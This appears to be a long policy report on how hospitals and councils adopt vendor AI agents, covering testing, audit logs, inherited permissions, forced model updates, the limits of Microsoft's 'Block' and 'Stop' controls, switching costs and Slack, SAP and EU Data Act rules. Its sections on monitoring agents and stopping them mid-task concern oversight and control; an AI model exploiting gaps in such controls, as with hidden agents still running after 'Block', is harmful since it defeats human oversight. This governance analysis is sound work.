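Hospitals are now adopting generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes and is closer to the agents that vendors are adding to patient records. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. The share using generative AI integrated with the patient record nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

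Record vendors are less dominant in generative AI than in predictive AI. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from third parties and 61% had tools from their record vendor. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Record vendors are stronger in work done inside the record. Among hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients through their portal, 77% relied solely on the record vendor's tools, and for discharge summaries the share was 67%. An agent that has to read and change the record is more like these uses than like a separate note-taking tool.

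The study did not measure how often hospitals test generative AI, which is harder to test than a model that predicts sepsis. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with a diagnosis, but a discharge summary has no single correct version, so a reviewer has to read the patient's chart and look for omissions as well as false statements.

The 2024 survey provides some evidence about which hospitals adopted generative AI first. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals already using it with those planning to start within a year. Hospitals that used their record vendor's predictive models were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be using generative AI already. Hospitals that carried out all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12.1 points less likely to be using it already than hospitals that carried out one. Careful hospitals may have waited for better evidence. Hospitals that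 carried out none of the checks were also less likely to have started early, so the results do not show that the least careful hospitals started first.

### Whether vendor supply reduces testing

The study of the 2023 survey found that hospitals that developed their own models tested models more often. One explanation is that hospitals that buy models trust the vendor and see no need to check. Another is that building and testing models take the same skills, so hospitals that can afford data scientists do both. The researchers favoured the second explanation. They also found more testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those in larger systems.

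The 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues allow a rough comparison. The testing columns appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Uses the record vendor's models | Tests for accuracy | Tests for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 79% | 76% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 86% | 53% | 43% |
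| Non-profit | 89% | 72% | 55% |
| For-profit | 25% | 83% | 83% |
| Customer of the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Customer of another record vendor | 59% | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals and those in larger systems were about equally likely to use their record vendor's models, but the independents were far less likely to test them. The gap in accuracy testing grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Government-owned and non-profit hospitals show a similar pattern. Vendor supply hardly varies between the groups, so it cannot explain these differences. Money and staff are more likely causes. Bielick and colleagues note that local testing takes funds, expertise and enough patients, and that the hospitals least able to pay for it often serve the people most at risk from a faulty model.

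For-profit hospitals fit the other explanation better, because few of them used their vendor's models and most tested the models they used. But large chains own many of these hospitals, so the figures may reflect a few head-office decisions.

Customers of Epic, the leading record vendor, tested more than other vendors' customers, even though nearly all of them used Epic's models. This counts against a simple reading of Burnat and Davidson's model, in which buyers monitor less when switching vendors is hard. But Epic's customers are often large and well funded, which could hide such an effect. Epic also released free software in 2024 that makes testing easier by comparing a model's predictions with a hospital's own results. The software cannot explain the whole gap, because Epic's customers already tested more in 2023.

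The survey cannot show whether a hospital checks its vendor's models less than its own, because its questions cover all of a hospital's models together. A hospital with five models of its own and five from its vendor could test only its own and report that it tested some. Separate questions about the two groups would allow a comparison within the same hospital, with the same budget and staff. On the present evidence, a shortage of resources explains more of the difference in testing than vendor supply does. A right to test would therefore do little for many small hospitals unless they also had help to use it.

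### Whether a single vendor makes auditing easier

Buying the platform and its agents from one vendor can simplify an audit. Microsoft lets customers audit agents much as they audit staff, using the same log and search tools. The log covers agents' interactions with people, tools and one another. If the council's housing agent passed a request to a second agent that ordered parts, an investigator could follow the whole sequence in one place. With two vendors, the investigator would have to match separate logs, which might use different names for the same user and keep records for different periods. Common log formats would reduce this work.

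A single permission system also helps, because the council can see what an agent can open by checking one set of access rights. With six products, it would have to check six sets and work out how they interact, and a mistake in any of them could expose tenants' files.

Part of this advantage comes from the vendor's control of the platform. Agents made with Microsoft's own tools send their records to Agent 365 automatically once the customer has a licence. The developer of an outside agent has to build the connection and decide what to send. An outside agent can therefore look harder to audit on Microsoft's platform even if its maker keeps excellent records elsewhere.

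A single system can also have gaps the buyer does not expect. Microsoft lets an institution label files as confidential, and the log records when an agent opens a labelled file. But new documents created by an Agent 365 agent do not inherit the label. If the agent copied details from a confidential file into a new summary, an investigator searching by label would find the file but not the summary.

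Even so, a small IT team is more likely to keep up with one log than with several. But the vendor whose agent is under suspicion also decides what the log contains. The council can guard against this by keeping its own copy of the log and checking a sample against records the vendor does not control, such as the repair contractor's job sheets.

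## What a buyer can configure

Once the council knows that its housing agent ranks some tenants wrongly, it needs a setting that fixes the fault or at least limits its effects. Seven settings largely decide what an embedded agent does. The vendor chooses the defaults for most of them, which apply unless the buyer changes them. The table describes the settings in Microsoft's office suite, based mainly on Microsoft's guidance for administrators.

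| Setting | Starting position | What the buyer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent is on | Microsoft decides, agent by agent | Administrators can block agents or uninstall them |
| Who may use it | Varies by agent | Administrators can install most agents for everyone or for chosen groups |
| What data it reads | Whatever its user can already open | The buyer can narrow its users' access |
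| Which actions need approval | An administrator approves the agent's requested permissions once, at installation | Administrators can refuse the request |
| Which model runs | Microsoft decides | Administrators can turn off Anthropic's models; people who build custom agents can pick from a list |
| How long records last | 180 days for the standard log, 30 days for detailed records of agents' actions | The buyer can pay to keep the standard log longer, or export its records |
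| How the agent stops | It stays available until someone intervenes | Depends on the tool that made the agent |

Two of Microsoft's own agents, Researcher and Analyst, are exceptions to the second row. An administrator can block them for the whole organisation but cannot limit them to chosen users.

Other platforms have different defaults. Oracle's agents keep the finance system's approval rules, so a payment that needed a manager's approval before should still need it. A Salesforce buyer that keeps the default settings has no record of its agents' actions.

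### Inherited permissions

An agent that acts for a user can access whatever that user can. In most organisations, staff can open many files they have never seen, because a colleague shared a folder too widely or they changed roles and kept their old access. These errors used to do little harm because a person had to know that a file existed before opening it, but an agent searches everything it can access.

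Suppose that in 2019 a personnel officer at the council meant to share a folder of 60 grievance files with one colleague, but shared it with all staff. For seven years 4,000 people could open the folder, and nobody noticed the mistake. Then a team leader asked the office assistant to summarise what the council knew about a new colleague, and the answer mentioned a grievance from 2018. The permission system worked correctly, because the team leader had permission to open the file.

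Turning the assistant off would stop such answers but leave the folder open. Telling it not to discuss personnel matters would be unreliable, because the model would have to follow the instruction every time. The council should correct the folder's sharing settings, which would close it to every agent at once. Microsoft's chief executive argues more generally in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that controls on what a model can access must sit outside the model, an idea he traces to a security principle from the 1970s.

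Some agents have their own access rights instead of borrowing a user's. These agents do not inherit the team leader's excess access, but they can pass information to people who should not have it. If the housing agent is allowed to read tenants' medical notes, an officer without that permission could get their contents by asking the agent.

Agents can also share rights. Foundry, Microsoft's developer tool for building agents, gives each agent its own identity, but agents that run through a project's common connection point share one, so access that the council grants for one of them also applies to the others. Microsoft advises against using the shared connection for live work. Routine administration can also widen access, because an administrator who gives an agent a new owner also gives that person any files the previous owner uploaded to it.

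### From notice to forced update

In spring 2026 Microsoft retired one version of Claude from Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool. The notice, which itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces, set out the timetable:

- On 30 April, customers could begin testing their agents on newer models.
- On 30 May, Microsoft would start moving every agent still on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.
- An administrator could postpone the move once, by 30 days, but had to change a setting before 30 May.
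- After 30 June, Microsoft would move all remaining agents.

The agents' instructions, connections and security controls would stay the same. Microsoft warned that responses might differ in tone, formatting or quality, and advised customers to test their most important agents.

The first window contained 20 working days in England. If all 40 of the council's agents had used Sonnet 4.5, staff would have had to test two a day. At 150 cases per agent, they would have had 6,000 answers to judge. The postponement would have added 22 working days. If the council had found a serious fault on the last of those days, it could have rewritten the agent's instructions, chosen another supported model or taken the agent out of service, but it could not have kept the old version.

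Customers who build declarative agents, a simpler type, have less say. These agents run on Copilot's own model with the customer's added instructions. Microsoft moved them to GPT-5.1 in January 2026 and to GPT-5.2 by late March, according to itelio, including its *Copilot extensibility*. Neither move required any action by administrators. Since GPT-5.1, Copilot has been able to choose between a fast model and a more advanced one for each request. Two similar repair requests could therefore go to different models on the same day, and a test would need enough cases to cover both.

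### A default that changed in stages

On 8 December 2025, Microsoft gave customers 30 days' notice, reproduced in itelio's *Coming Soon*, that Claude would be on by default for most commercial customers from 7 January. Customers in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) were exempt. Claude ran outside the EU Data Boundary, the area where Microsoft promises to keep European customers' data.

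A second setting then appeared for Excel and PowerPoint. According to itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, it was on for the European customers who received the notice and would take effect on 4 May 2026 unless they changed it. Claude would process the data outside the boundary, although Microsoft said it would encrypt the data and store none of it there. A council that had relied on January's default could therefore have been sending spreadsheets outside the boundary four months later.

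Microsoft again left Claude off by default in the same regions for editing in Word, according to its notice to customers. The wider UK default is due to change to "on" on 9 December 2026. A British buyer that never changed a setting would therefore have had different defaults depending on the application and the month. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of a legal team whose contract drafts might leave the boundary, and warns against assuming that one switch covers everything.

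A buyer that declines the new model can lose features. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research service for Microsoft's customers, noted in January that turning Claude off left Copilot's default OpenAI model in place but removed the separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents. Microsoft had no equivalent agents of its own. In June, it added that customers could not always tell which model a feature used. The standard log records the model after the feature has been used, which helps an investigation but not a decision about whether to use the feature.

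### Why test results do not carry over

Staff adjust an agent's instructions until the current model behaves as they want, but a new model may respond to the same instructions differently. For example, ECU Health's fix for overlong discharge summaries might make a new model cut too much.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the effect of updates on three OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 questions from public tests 50 times, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. The table gives four of their nine comparisons.

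| Update | Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |

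In every comparison, results improved on some questions and worsened on others. If the council's 150 test cases followed the pattern in the first row, the new model would get about three more right on average but do reliably worse on about 12. If those 12 were mostly requests in broken English, the higher average would hide the fault the council was trying to fix.

The 3.9-point fall in the third row almost disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting errors. A person reading an answer might not care about these errors, but they can matter when an agent's output goes straight into a database.

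Office work is more complex than test questions, and an agent can also fail at it by doing too much. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports on 711 simulated business tasks, each run five times and scored on whether the database ended up exactly right. GPT-5.5 succeeded 65.7% of the time at a medium setting, compared with 62.0% and 57.0% for two versions of GPT-5.6, although the newer models did better on most public tests. In the workflows that went from reliable success to reliable failure, two-thirds of the failures involved an unnecessary action or a wrong value. A housing agent with this fault might rank a request correctly and then open a second repair job, which a test that checked only the ranking would miss.

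Toloka sells evaluations, so it has an interest in showing that customers need them. It also tested the two generations in different months and cannot rule out an unseen change in the service. It reports that the other 11 updates it examined within model families all brought improvements, so its results do not suggest that updates usually make agents worse.

Earlier models had the same problem. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the search company Tursio's instructions passed all its tests on one version of GPT-4, but only 98% and 97.3% of them on two later models. These failures were enough to interrupt the company's automated process for releasing software.

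After a model update, the council would do better to rerun its whole test set, with several runs for the cases that matter most. Retesting only the cases most likely to fail would save work, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, that worked across all the updates and tasks it examined. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller models in which running each case once missed 42% of the reliable changes.

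### The vendor's case for central control

A vendor with thousands of customers has good reasons to keep them on one version. It can fix a security flaw once for every customer. If customers could choose their version, the vendor would have to test each fix on every version in use, and customers who delayed updating would remain exposed. Small buyers with few technical staff gain the most from a single version. The vendor also depends on model providers, which retire their own models.

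These reasons are stronger for security fixes than for model changes. Microsoft cited newer capabilities, consistent support and long-term reliability as its reasons for retiring Sonnet 4.5, and mentioned no security flaw. A bank that has to validate an agent before using it on loan applications may reasonably prefer a slightly older model it has already tested to a better, untested one.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) places the greatest duty on the buyer. It proposes that the buyer suspend an agent as soon as the provider changes the model, discard the old record of normal behaviour, and reinstate the agent only after it passes a new validation. This would protect tenants from an untested model, but during each suspension they would depend on whatever staff the council could find to sort repairs by hand. The model changed twice between January and March, so the council would have suspended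 its declarative agents twice in that period.

A longer overlap between versions would suit both vendors and buyers better. The vendor could fix permission checks and other software around the model immediately, while buyers with high-risk uses took longer to switch models. Microsoft already runs old and new models side by side for short periods. According to its documentation, when it retired GPT-4o from most Copilot Studio agents in October 2025, it let customers keep the model for 30 more days and made an exception for one of its US government clouds. Supporting an extra version costs money, but the exception suggests that Microsoft can do it for customers it considers important. Whether other buyers get the same treatment depends on the change-control terms they negotiate.

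### Managing several vendors' agents from one product

Agent 365, the source of Microsoft's detailed agent records, also supervises agents from other companies. Microsoft (2025) described it as a registry of an organisation's agents with tools for controlling access, monitoring activity and quarantining unapproved agents. It went on general sale on 1 May 2026, both separately and as part of the E7 suite, which costs $99 per user per month, according to Redress Compliance.

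The product gave administrators less control over outside agents than over Microsoft's own. At launch, a preview feature could find and list agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds. The ability to start, stop or delete them was due "soon", according to the launch announcement that WWT republished. Microsoft also planned to find agents running on staff computers, beginning with OpenClaw, and to let administrators block common ways of running it. GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code were to follow (Microsoft, 2026).

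Microsoft runs the platform, so it is well placed to compile a single list of agents. But it also sells some of those agents, the product that supervises them and the platform on which outside agents depend. It could make its own agents easier to approve or make rivals' agents look riskier. Administrators cannot limit Microsoft's Researcher and Analyst agents to chosen groups, which is a small example of unequal treatment. The reason may be innocent, because Microsoft builds both on the same foundation as Copilot and presents them as tools within it.

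Nadella argues in his essay that validation must be independent of the intelligence being validated. The principle concerns models, but it applies equally well to a company that supervises its own products. Sofi, writing in ProMarket, sees a similar conflict of interest in Nadella's earlier advice that businesses should be able to switch models easily. Sofi considers the advice sound but says it would also direct spending to Microsoft's cloud, which profits whichever model businesses choose.

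A buyer can test for unequal treatment by placing the same restriction on a Microsoft agent and a non-Microsoft one, having each attempt the restricted action, and checking whether the restriction holds for both and whether the product records both attempts in the same detail.

### Stopping an agent

In the October 2026 essay, Nadella wrote that companies should design their systems so that an authorised person would "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", and compared this to an emergency brake. Microsoft's documentation, part of which predates the essay, describes a more limited set of controls.

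The most prominent control, a button marked "Block", has different effects on different agents.

| Type of agent | Effect of "Block" |
|---|---|
| Researcher and Analyst | Makes the agent unavailable to the whole organisation |
| Made in Agent Builder or Copilot Studio | Removes the agent from Copilot and from other Microsoft applications, such as Outlook and Teams |
| Made in SharePoint | Removes the agent from Copilot Chat, but not from SharePoint, OneDrive or Teams |
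| Made in Foundry | Hides the agent from Copilot users, but leaves it working elsewhere |

The SharePoint row is based on Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System*, which describes the limit as it stood when the feature launched. An administrator who blocked such an agent and saw it disappear from Copilot could easily think it had stopped running.

Foundry has a stronger control, "Stop", which removes the agent's computing power and makes it unavailable everywhere. It works on agents that developers have published as applications. For other Foundry agents, Microsoft lists deletion but not stopping, and deletion is permanent. Stopping an agent requires a role that a global administrator can take on, but an administrator responsible only for AI has to ask someone else. Stopping an application that several organisations use cuts off all of them.

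A buyer can also disable the agent's identity, which prevents it from getting new sign-in tokens, according to Microsoft. An agent that already has a valid token may continue working until the token expires.

None of these controls lets a person pause a single task, inspect it and then resume it. Suppose a Foundry agent is closing 300 repair requests that it has mistaken for duplicates, and an officer notices after 40. "Block" could hide the agent from Copilot users while it went on closing requests. "Stop" should prevent most of the remaining 260 closures, but it would also interrupt any other work the agent was doing, and staff would still have to use the log to find and reopen the first 40. To learn how long a stop takes, the council can give the agent a long, harmless task on test data and have the person on night duty try to halt it.

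## What it takes to switch

After the council stops its housing agent, someone still has to sort the repair requests. The council can keep its office suite and replace only the agent, or it can switch to another suite and use the agents that come with it. Replacing only the agent costs much less, but the suite's vendor has to let a rival's agent read and act on the council's records.

### What has to move

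An agent's written instructions are the easiest part of it to copy, while its stored memory (the facts and corrections it keeps between conversations) is much harder.

| Part | Replacing the agent only | Leaving the platform | What usually stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Records stay where they are, and the new agent needs access | Every record, file and message has to move | Indexes the vendor built from the data |
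| Instructions | Staff copy their own text and adapt it to the new model | The same | The vendor's core instructions |
| Tool links | Staff rebuild them on the same platform | Staff rebuild them on a new platform | The vendor's built-in connections |
| Permissions | The new agent needs an account and access rights | The buyer recreates accounts and rights for all staff | Rules that only the old platform supports |
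| Stored memory | Staff export it if the product allows | The same | Anything the vendor trained into a model |
| Test cases | The buyer's own cases still apply | Cases need converting to the new record formats | The vendor's own tests |
| Logs | The buyer exports them before the contract ends | The same | Records the vendor deleted or never exposed |

Many agents search documents with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings from different models aren't compatible, so a buyer that changes models usually has to generate them again from the original documents. The software company 6sense lists embeddings among the hardest things to move, along with models given extra training, instructions tuned to one model's quirks, and the history of past evaluations. It told IT Brew that it keeps these to a minimum.

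Suppose housing officers have corrected the agent's rankings for two years. If the product stores each correction as a note, the council can copy the notes into a new agent. If the vendor used the corrections to train a model, the council can't take that model with it. It can repeat the training elsewhere only if it kept its own copy of the corrections.

Philipp Herzig, chief technology officer of SAP, which sells finance and personnel systems, concedes part of this. He said that tailored uses of AI inevitably bring some lock-in, but that customers with fairly generic uses can still change models (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). If so, the council could easily replace the agent that drafts minutes, but would find it harder to replace the housing agent, which is worth more to it.

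Many institutions are not sure what they would have to move. "We're just not even sure what we need to migrate," Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew. Carlsson added that vendors often subsidise early use, so staff can start agents cheaply, and the IT department then has to maintain them.

### The cost of each exit

These invented figures split the council's £1.5 million switching cost between the agents and the platform.

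| Cost | Replacing the agents only | Leaving the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding 40 agents | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Retesting them | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Retraining staff to use them | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Three months of double licences | £240,000 | £240,000 |
| Moving data | – | £400,000 |
| Replacing identity and security tools | – | £280,000 |
| Further retraining | – | £300,000 |
| Total | £520,000 | £1,500,000 |

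The retesting budget allows £10 to run and judge each answer, at 150 test cases per agent. The council's largest cost in replacing the agents is paying for both products for three months so that staff can compare them before relying on the new one. If a rival supplied its product free for those three months, the total would fall to £280,000.

If the council can replace a bad agent only by leaving the platform, it will tolerate a premium of up to about £551,000 a year over a three-year contract, or £138 per member of staff. If it can replace the agents alone, the same formula gives about £191,000, or £48 per member of staff. The lower ceiling also means the council will tolerate less poor service from the agents before replacing them.

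This protection depends on the agents being priced separately. If they come free with the suite, the council has to pay the rival's full price as well as the £520,000. The vendor can also raise the price of the suite itself, because the council would still have to spend £1.5 million to escape that increase, even if it can replace the agents on their own.

An access fee can also undo the benefit. Every pound a year that the platform's vendor charges to give a rival agent access adds a pound to the premium the council will tolerate on the vendor's own agents. A fee of about £360,000 a year, which is only £7.50 per member of staff per month, brings the maximum premium back to £551,000.

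### Microsoft's Work IQ

Microsoft's Work IQ supplies agents with context from an organisation's mail, calendar, files, chats and other systems. According to Emergent Software's *Work IQ Explained*, an ordinary connection can give an agent an email, while Work IQ also helps it find the email relevant to the task. When a tenant writes "still no heating", for instance, the agent might need the reply a housing officer sent last week.

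On 3 June 2026 an anonymous provider of AI services complained to the CMA that Microsoft required a Copilot licence for many ways of accessing Work IQ. A customer that wanted a rival's agent to use Work IQ might therefore have to buy Microsoft's assistant as well. The provider also said that Graph, Microsoft's ordinary interface to the same data, did not appear to match what Copilot could do with Teams meetings, protected files and documents open in Office.

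Microsoft's documentation supported the complaint about licences. The *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)*, in a version from that spring, stated that customers must have a Copilot licence to use the Work IQ servers through which agents connect. At the list price of $30 per user per month, licences for all 4,000 council staff would cost $1.44 million a year, far more than replacing the agents.

Microsoft then made the Work IQ interface generally available on 16 June, and its *Work IQ overview* now describes access as independent of Copilot licensing, with charges based on use. This change answers the complaint better than Microsoft's general argument to the CMA that customers freely combine its products with other companies'.

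Some connections may still require a Copilot licence. TrueFoundry's *Work IQ MCP server*, a set-up guide from another software company, lists one as a requirement for every user of one tool, "ask". According to a Runlayer guide, an older Work IQ search server rejects requests from users without a licence. Outside guides may be out of date, so a buyer should test the exact connection it needs with an unlicensed account.

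The new terms also treat Microsoft's agents and outside agents differently. A Copilot licence covers Work IQ inside Copilot, but Microsoft charges for each use by a third-party or customer-built agent, even if the user has a licence. Licensing School's *Work IQ FAQs* (2026) confirms that the $30 licence includes no allowance for such use. A council that already pays for Copilot would face an extra, variable bill for trying a rival. Copilot and outside agents both use Microsoft's computing power, but customers get Copilot for a flat fee.

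Work IQ has advantages for oversight. Microsoft runs each request with a particular user's access rights, checks it against the organisation's rules and logs it. A council that connected a rival's agent through Work IQ would have a record of what the agent read, even if the rival kept poor logs.

The anonymous provider wants the CMA to require Microsoft to build its own AI products on the same public interfaces it offers competitors, and to let customers export all their work context. The CMA intends to look at making it easier for outside developers to connect their products, according to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026).

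### Slack's limits on outside AI

Slack, Salesforce's messaging product, restricted outside software a year earlier. On 29 May 2025 it announced new terms for its application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. The terms took effect immediately for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025).

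Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) set out a limit of one request a minute and 15 messages per request, or 21,600 messages a day, for apps sold outside Slack's marketplace. At that rate, an app would need about 93 days to copy an organisation's two million messages. Apps that Slack had reviewed for its marketplace kept their higher limits, and the restriction did not apply to software that customers built for their own use. A buyer with enough staff to build its own agent could therefore avoid the limit.

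Slack said in *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) that it introduced the limits because unvetted apps could use the two affected functions to extract large amounts of sensitive conversation. That risk is real, and a rate limit addresses it directly.

National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reports that the terms for Slack data prohibited bulk export and lasting copies or indexes, which many customers had relied on. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) reports that Glean, which sells workplace search, said customers could no longer add Slack data to their Glean index, which was "hampering your ability to use your data".

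There is also a security case for this rule. If the council removed someone from a private channel, another company's app might keep answering that person's questions from its copy of the channel. But Slack could have required outside companies to keep permissions and deletions up to date in their copies. Instead it banned the copies, which also prevented reviewed apps from building one index across Slack, email and documents.

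Slack offers a search interface instead, which lets an outside agent look up messages with the user's permissions and give them to a model as context. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* forbids apps from storing the results or training models on them. Outside agents can search by meaning only if the customer's plan includes Slack's AI search. Otherwise, they have to match keywords. As with Work IQ under its old terms, a customer has to buy the platform's AI features to get the best performance from a rival's agent.

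In October 2025, Slack opened the search interface to partners including Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, according to Salesforce's *Slack Expands Platform to Power Secure, Context-Aware AI Apps and Agents* (2025). Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026) objects that Slack restricted outside models in the name of privacy and a year later brought Anthropic's model into its channels. Slack could reply that it can check a partner's security in a way that it can't check an unknown app's. But Slack decides who becomes a partner, and a customer that prefers another company's agent has to wait for Slack to approve it.

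### SAP's policy on outside agents

SAP's restriction covers more of what an agent does. Its API policy, published on 27 April 2026, bars customers from connecting its software to AI systems that plan, select or carry out sequences of API calls, except through routes that SAP endorses (SAP (2026)). An agent that looked up a tenant's age and then wrote a ranking into a database would fit that description. The policy also bars large-scale data extraction outside those routes, so it affects customers leaving the platform as well as those replacing an agent. SAP may slow, suspend or end access for customers that break the rules.

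The German-speaking user group DSAG asked for clarification two days later in *New SAP API Policy* (2026). Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urged IT chiefs to push back and warned of higher prices in 2027.

*SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from ASUG, another SAP user group, reports that SAP gave two main reasons at a customer briefing. The first was load. Agents often work by trial and error and send far more requests than people do, and in some products SAP had to slow certain customers down to protect others. The second was security, where SAP cited attacks on AI software suppliers and weaknesses in the new methods for connecting agents. Load is a good reason to limit traffic, but it would apply equally to an SAP agent that made as many requests.

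SAP also has a commercial reason. In a sponsored article, it argued that an outside agent that follows an order through delivery, billing and accounts learns the customer's data and also how SAP organises a business, a design the company has refined over five decades. SAP has a legitimate interest in protecting that design, but a rival's agent needs to know some of it to do the customer's work.

SAP has enforced the policy more narrowly than its wording allows. By July it had prohibited only one interface, ODP-RFC, which some customers used for bulk extraction. A security patch released on 9 June blocks that use, and customers can suspend the block until 31 December 2026 while they move to a permitted alternative. According to SAP's briefing slides (SAP, 2026), customers may use any company's AI through an endorsed route and do not have to adopt Joule, SAP's own assistant.

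The routes SAP endorses for outside agents differ in how much independence they leave the buyer. SAP prefers that outside agents pass requests to SAP's own agents, including Joule. A buyer that replaced Joule this way would still depend on an SAP agent to carry out the work, and would have to audit both agents. SAP's MCP Gateway lets an outside agent use selected functions directly and gives each agent its own credentials and a usage record, but it comes only with the two higher editions of SAP's integration product. Customers may also run another company's gateway, but they take on the security work and the risk.

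Herzig said in October that SAP's agent gateway ensures "full interoperability" with other companies' agents. SAP was still developing the gateway in July, so customers have had little time to test the claim. The policy also lets SAP decide which routes count as endorsed. A participant at the briefing pointed out that the policy was stricter than SAP's FAQ. SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ explains how to work within it. A buyer that relies on the FAQ's less strict wording should ask SAP to put it in the contract.

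### The EU Data Act

European law gives cloud customers a right to leave. The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers software that a vendor runs for its customers, such as an online office suite. It protects customers in the EU, so the British council could not rely on it, but a council in Ireland could. Its main switching rules are these:

- A contract may not require more than two months' notice of a switch.
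- The vendor then has up to 30 days to complete the transition, and must help the customer and keep the service running. If it can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible, it may take up to seven months.
- The customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate.
- After the transition, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.
- The vendor may charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing.

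An Irish council with the same costs would save very little from the end of switching charges. Most of the £1.5 million pays for staff time, new tools and a second set of licences, not fees the old vendor charges for leaving. Free data transfer might reduce the £400,000 for moving data, though most of that would probably be spent on converting and checking records. The Act still allows proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, which could matter to a buyer one year into a three-year agreement.

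The time limits are more useful. Two months' notice and a 30-day transition add up to about the three months that the council plans to run both products. A large bank that needs a year to move has the right to extend the transition, and the vendor must keep serving it in the meantime.

A buyer that replaces only the agent is in a less certain position. If it bought the agent separately, it can argue that it is switching from one service to another. If the agent came as a feature of the suite, the buyer is keeping the suite and adding a second service beside it. Article 34 extends several duties to services that customers use side by side, including the duty to provide open interfaces free of charge. Vendors may still pass on the cost of transferring data out.

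A European buyer could use the free-interface rule to challenge usage charges such as those for Work IQ. Microsoft could answer that Work IQ is a separate product, and more than an interface to the customer's data, because it selects and interprets information. That argument seems strong when Work IQ interprets information and weaker when it only provides access to mail and files.

The Act exempts vendors from some switching duties for a service whose main features they built mostly for one customer and do not sell widely. The duties do not apply to versions supplied for a limited time for testing and evaluation. Vendors release many agent features as previews, so a buyer that builds its work around a preview may have fewer rights when it leaves.

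In November 2025 the European Commission proposed further relief from switching duties as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The relief would cover contracts made before the rules applied, if they were with smaller vendors or for services that the vendor had adapted substantially to the customer's needs. A standard office suite from a large vendor would not qualify, but a heavily adapted finance or patient record system might.

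#### Whether agent settings and memory count

The Act defines exportable data as the customer's inputs to the service and outputs from it, including metadata, and whatever the customer's use generates directly or indirectly. The definition excludes material protected by intellectual property rights or as a trade secret. The customer may also take its digital assets, which, according to the Act's preamble, include information on settings, security and access rights.

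Under this wording, the council should be able to export the instructions its staff wrote for the housing agent, because they are the customer's input. It should also be able to export the agent's past rankings, the officers' corrections and the list of tools that the council switched on. The core instructions and the model belong to the vendor and would stay with it.

Memory falls between the two. The council has a strong claim to a note such as "Mrs Byrne's boiler failed twice last winter", because it came from the council's use of the service. If the vendor has turned thousands of corrections into adjustments to its model, it could call those adjustments a trade secret. They would be of little use in another model anyway, so the council would do better to demand the corrections themselves.

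Logs of the agent's actions also come from the customer's use, so most of them should count as exportable. Vendors may withhold data about the internal functioning of their service if releasing it would threaten trade secrets, but not if withholding it would impede or delay the switch. They must also list in the contract what customers can and can't export. A buyer can start by checking whether that list mentions agents at all. If it names only "documents and messages", the buyer may have to argue that it can export the agent's memory and settings too, just when it needs the vendor's help to leave.

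The Act entitles buyers to a usable copy of their data, but for software services it does not require that they end up with a working agent with the new provider. SAP accepts in its API policy that the policy cannot override legal duties on portability and switching. An SAP customer in the EU can therefore insist on an export even where the policy would otherwise restrict bulk extraction, though the policy may still determine which agents can work on the data while it stays in SAP's systems.

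### The forced exits of 2026

A government can force a buyer to change models even if the agent and the platform stay the same. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A buyer whose agent ran on either model lost access to that model without the 30-day test window that Microsoft had allowed for its spring update.

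Agents on older or smaller models were safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the new version in Copilot Studio, was not one of the two. A buyer that insisted on the most capable model available would have been more exposed than one that accepted a slightly weaker model.

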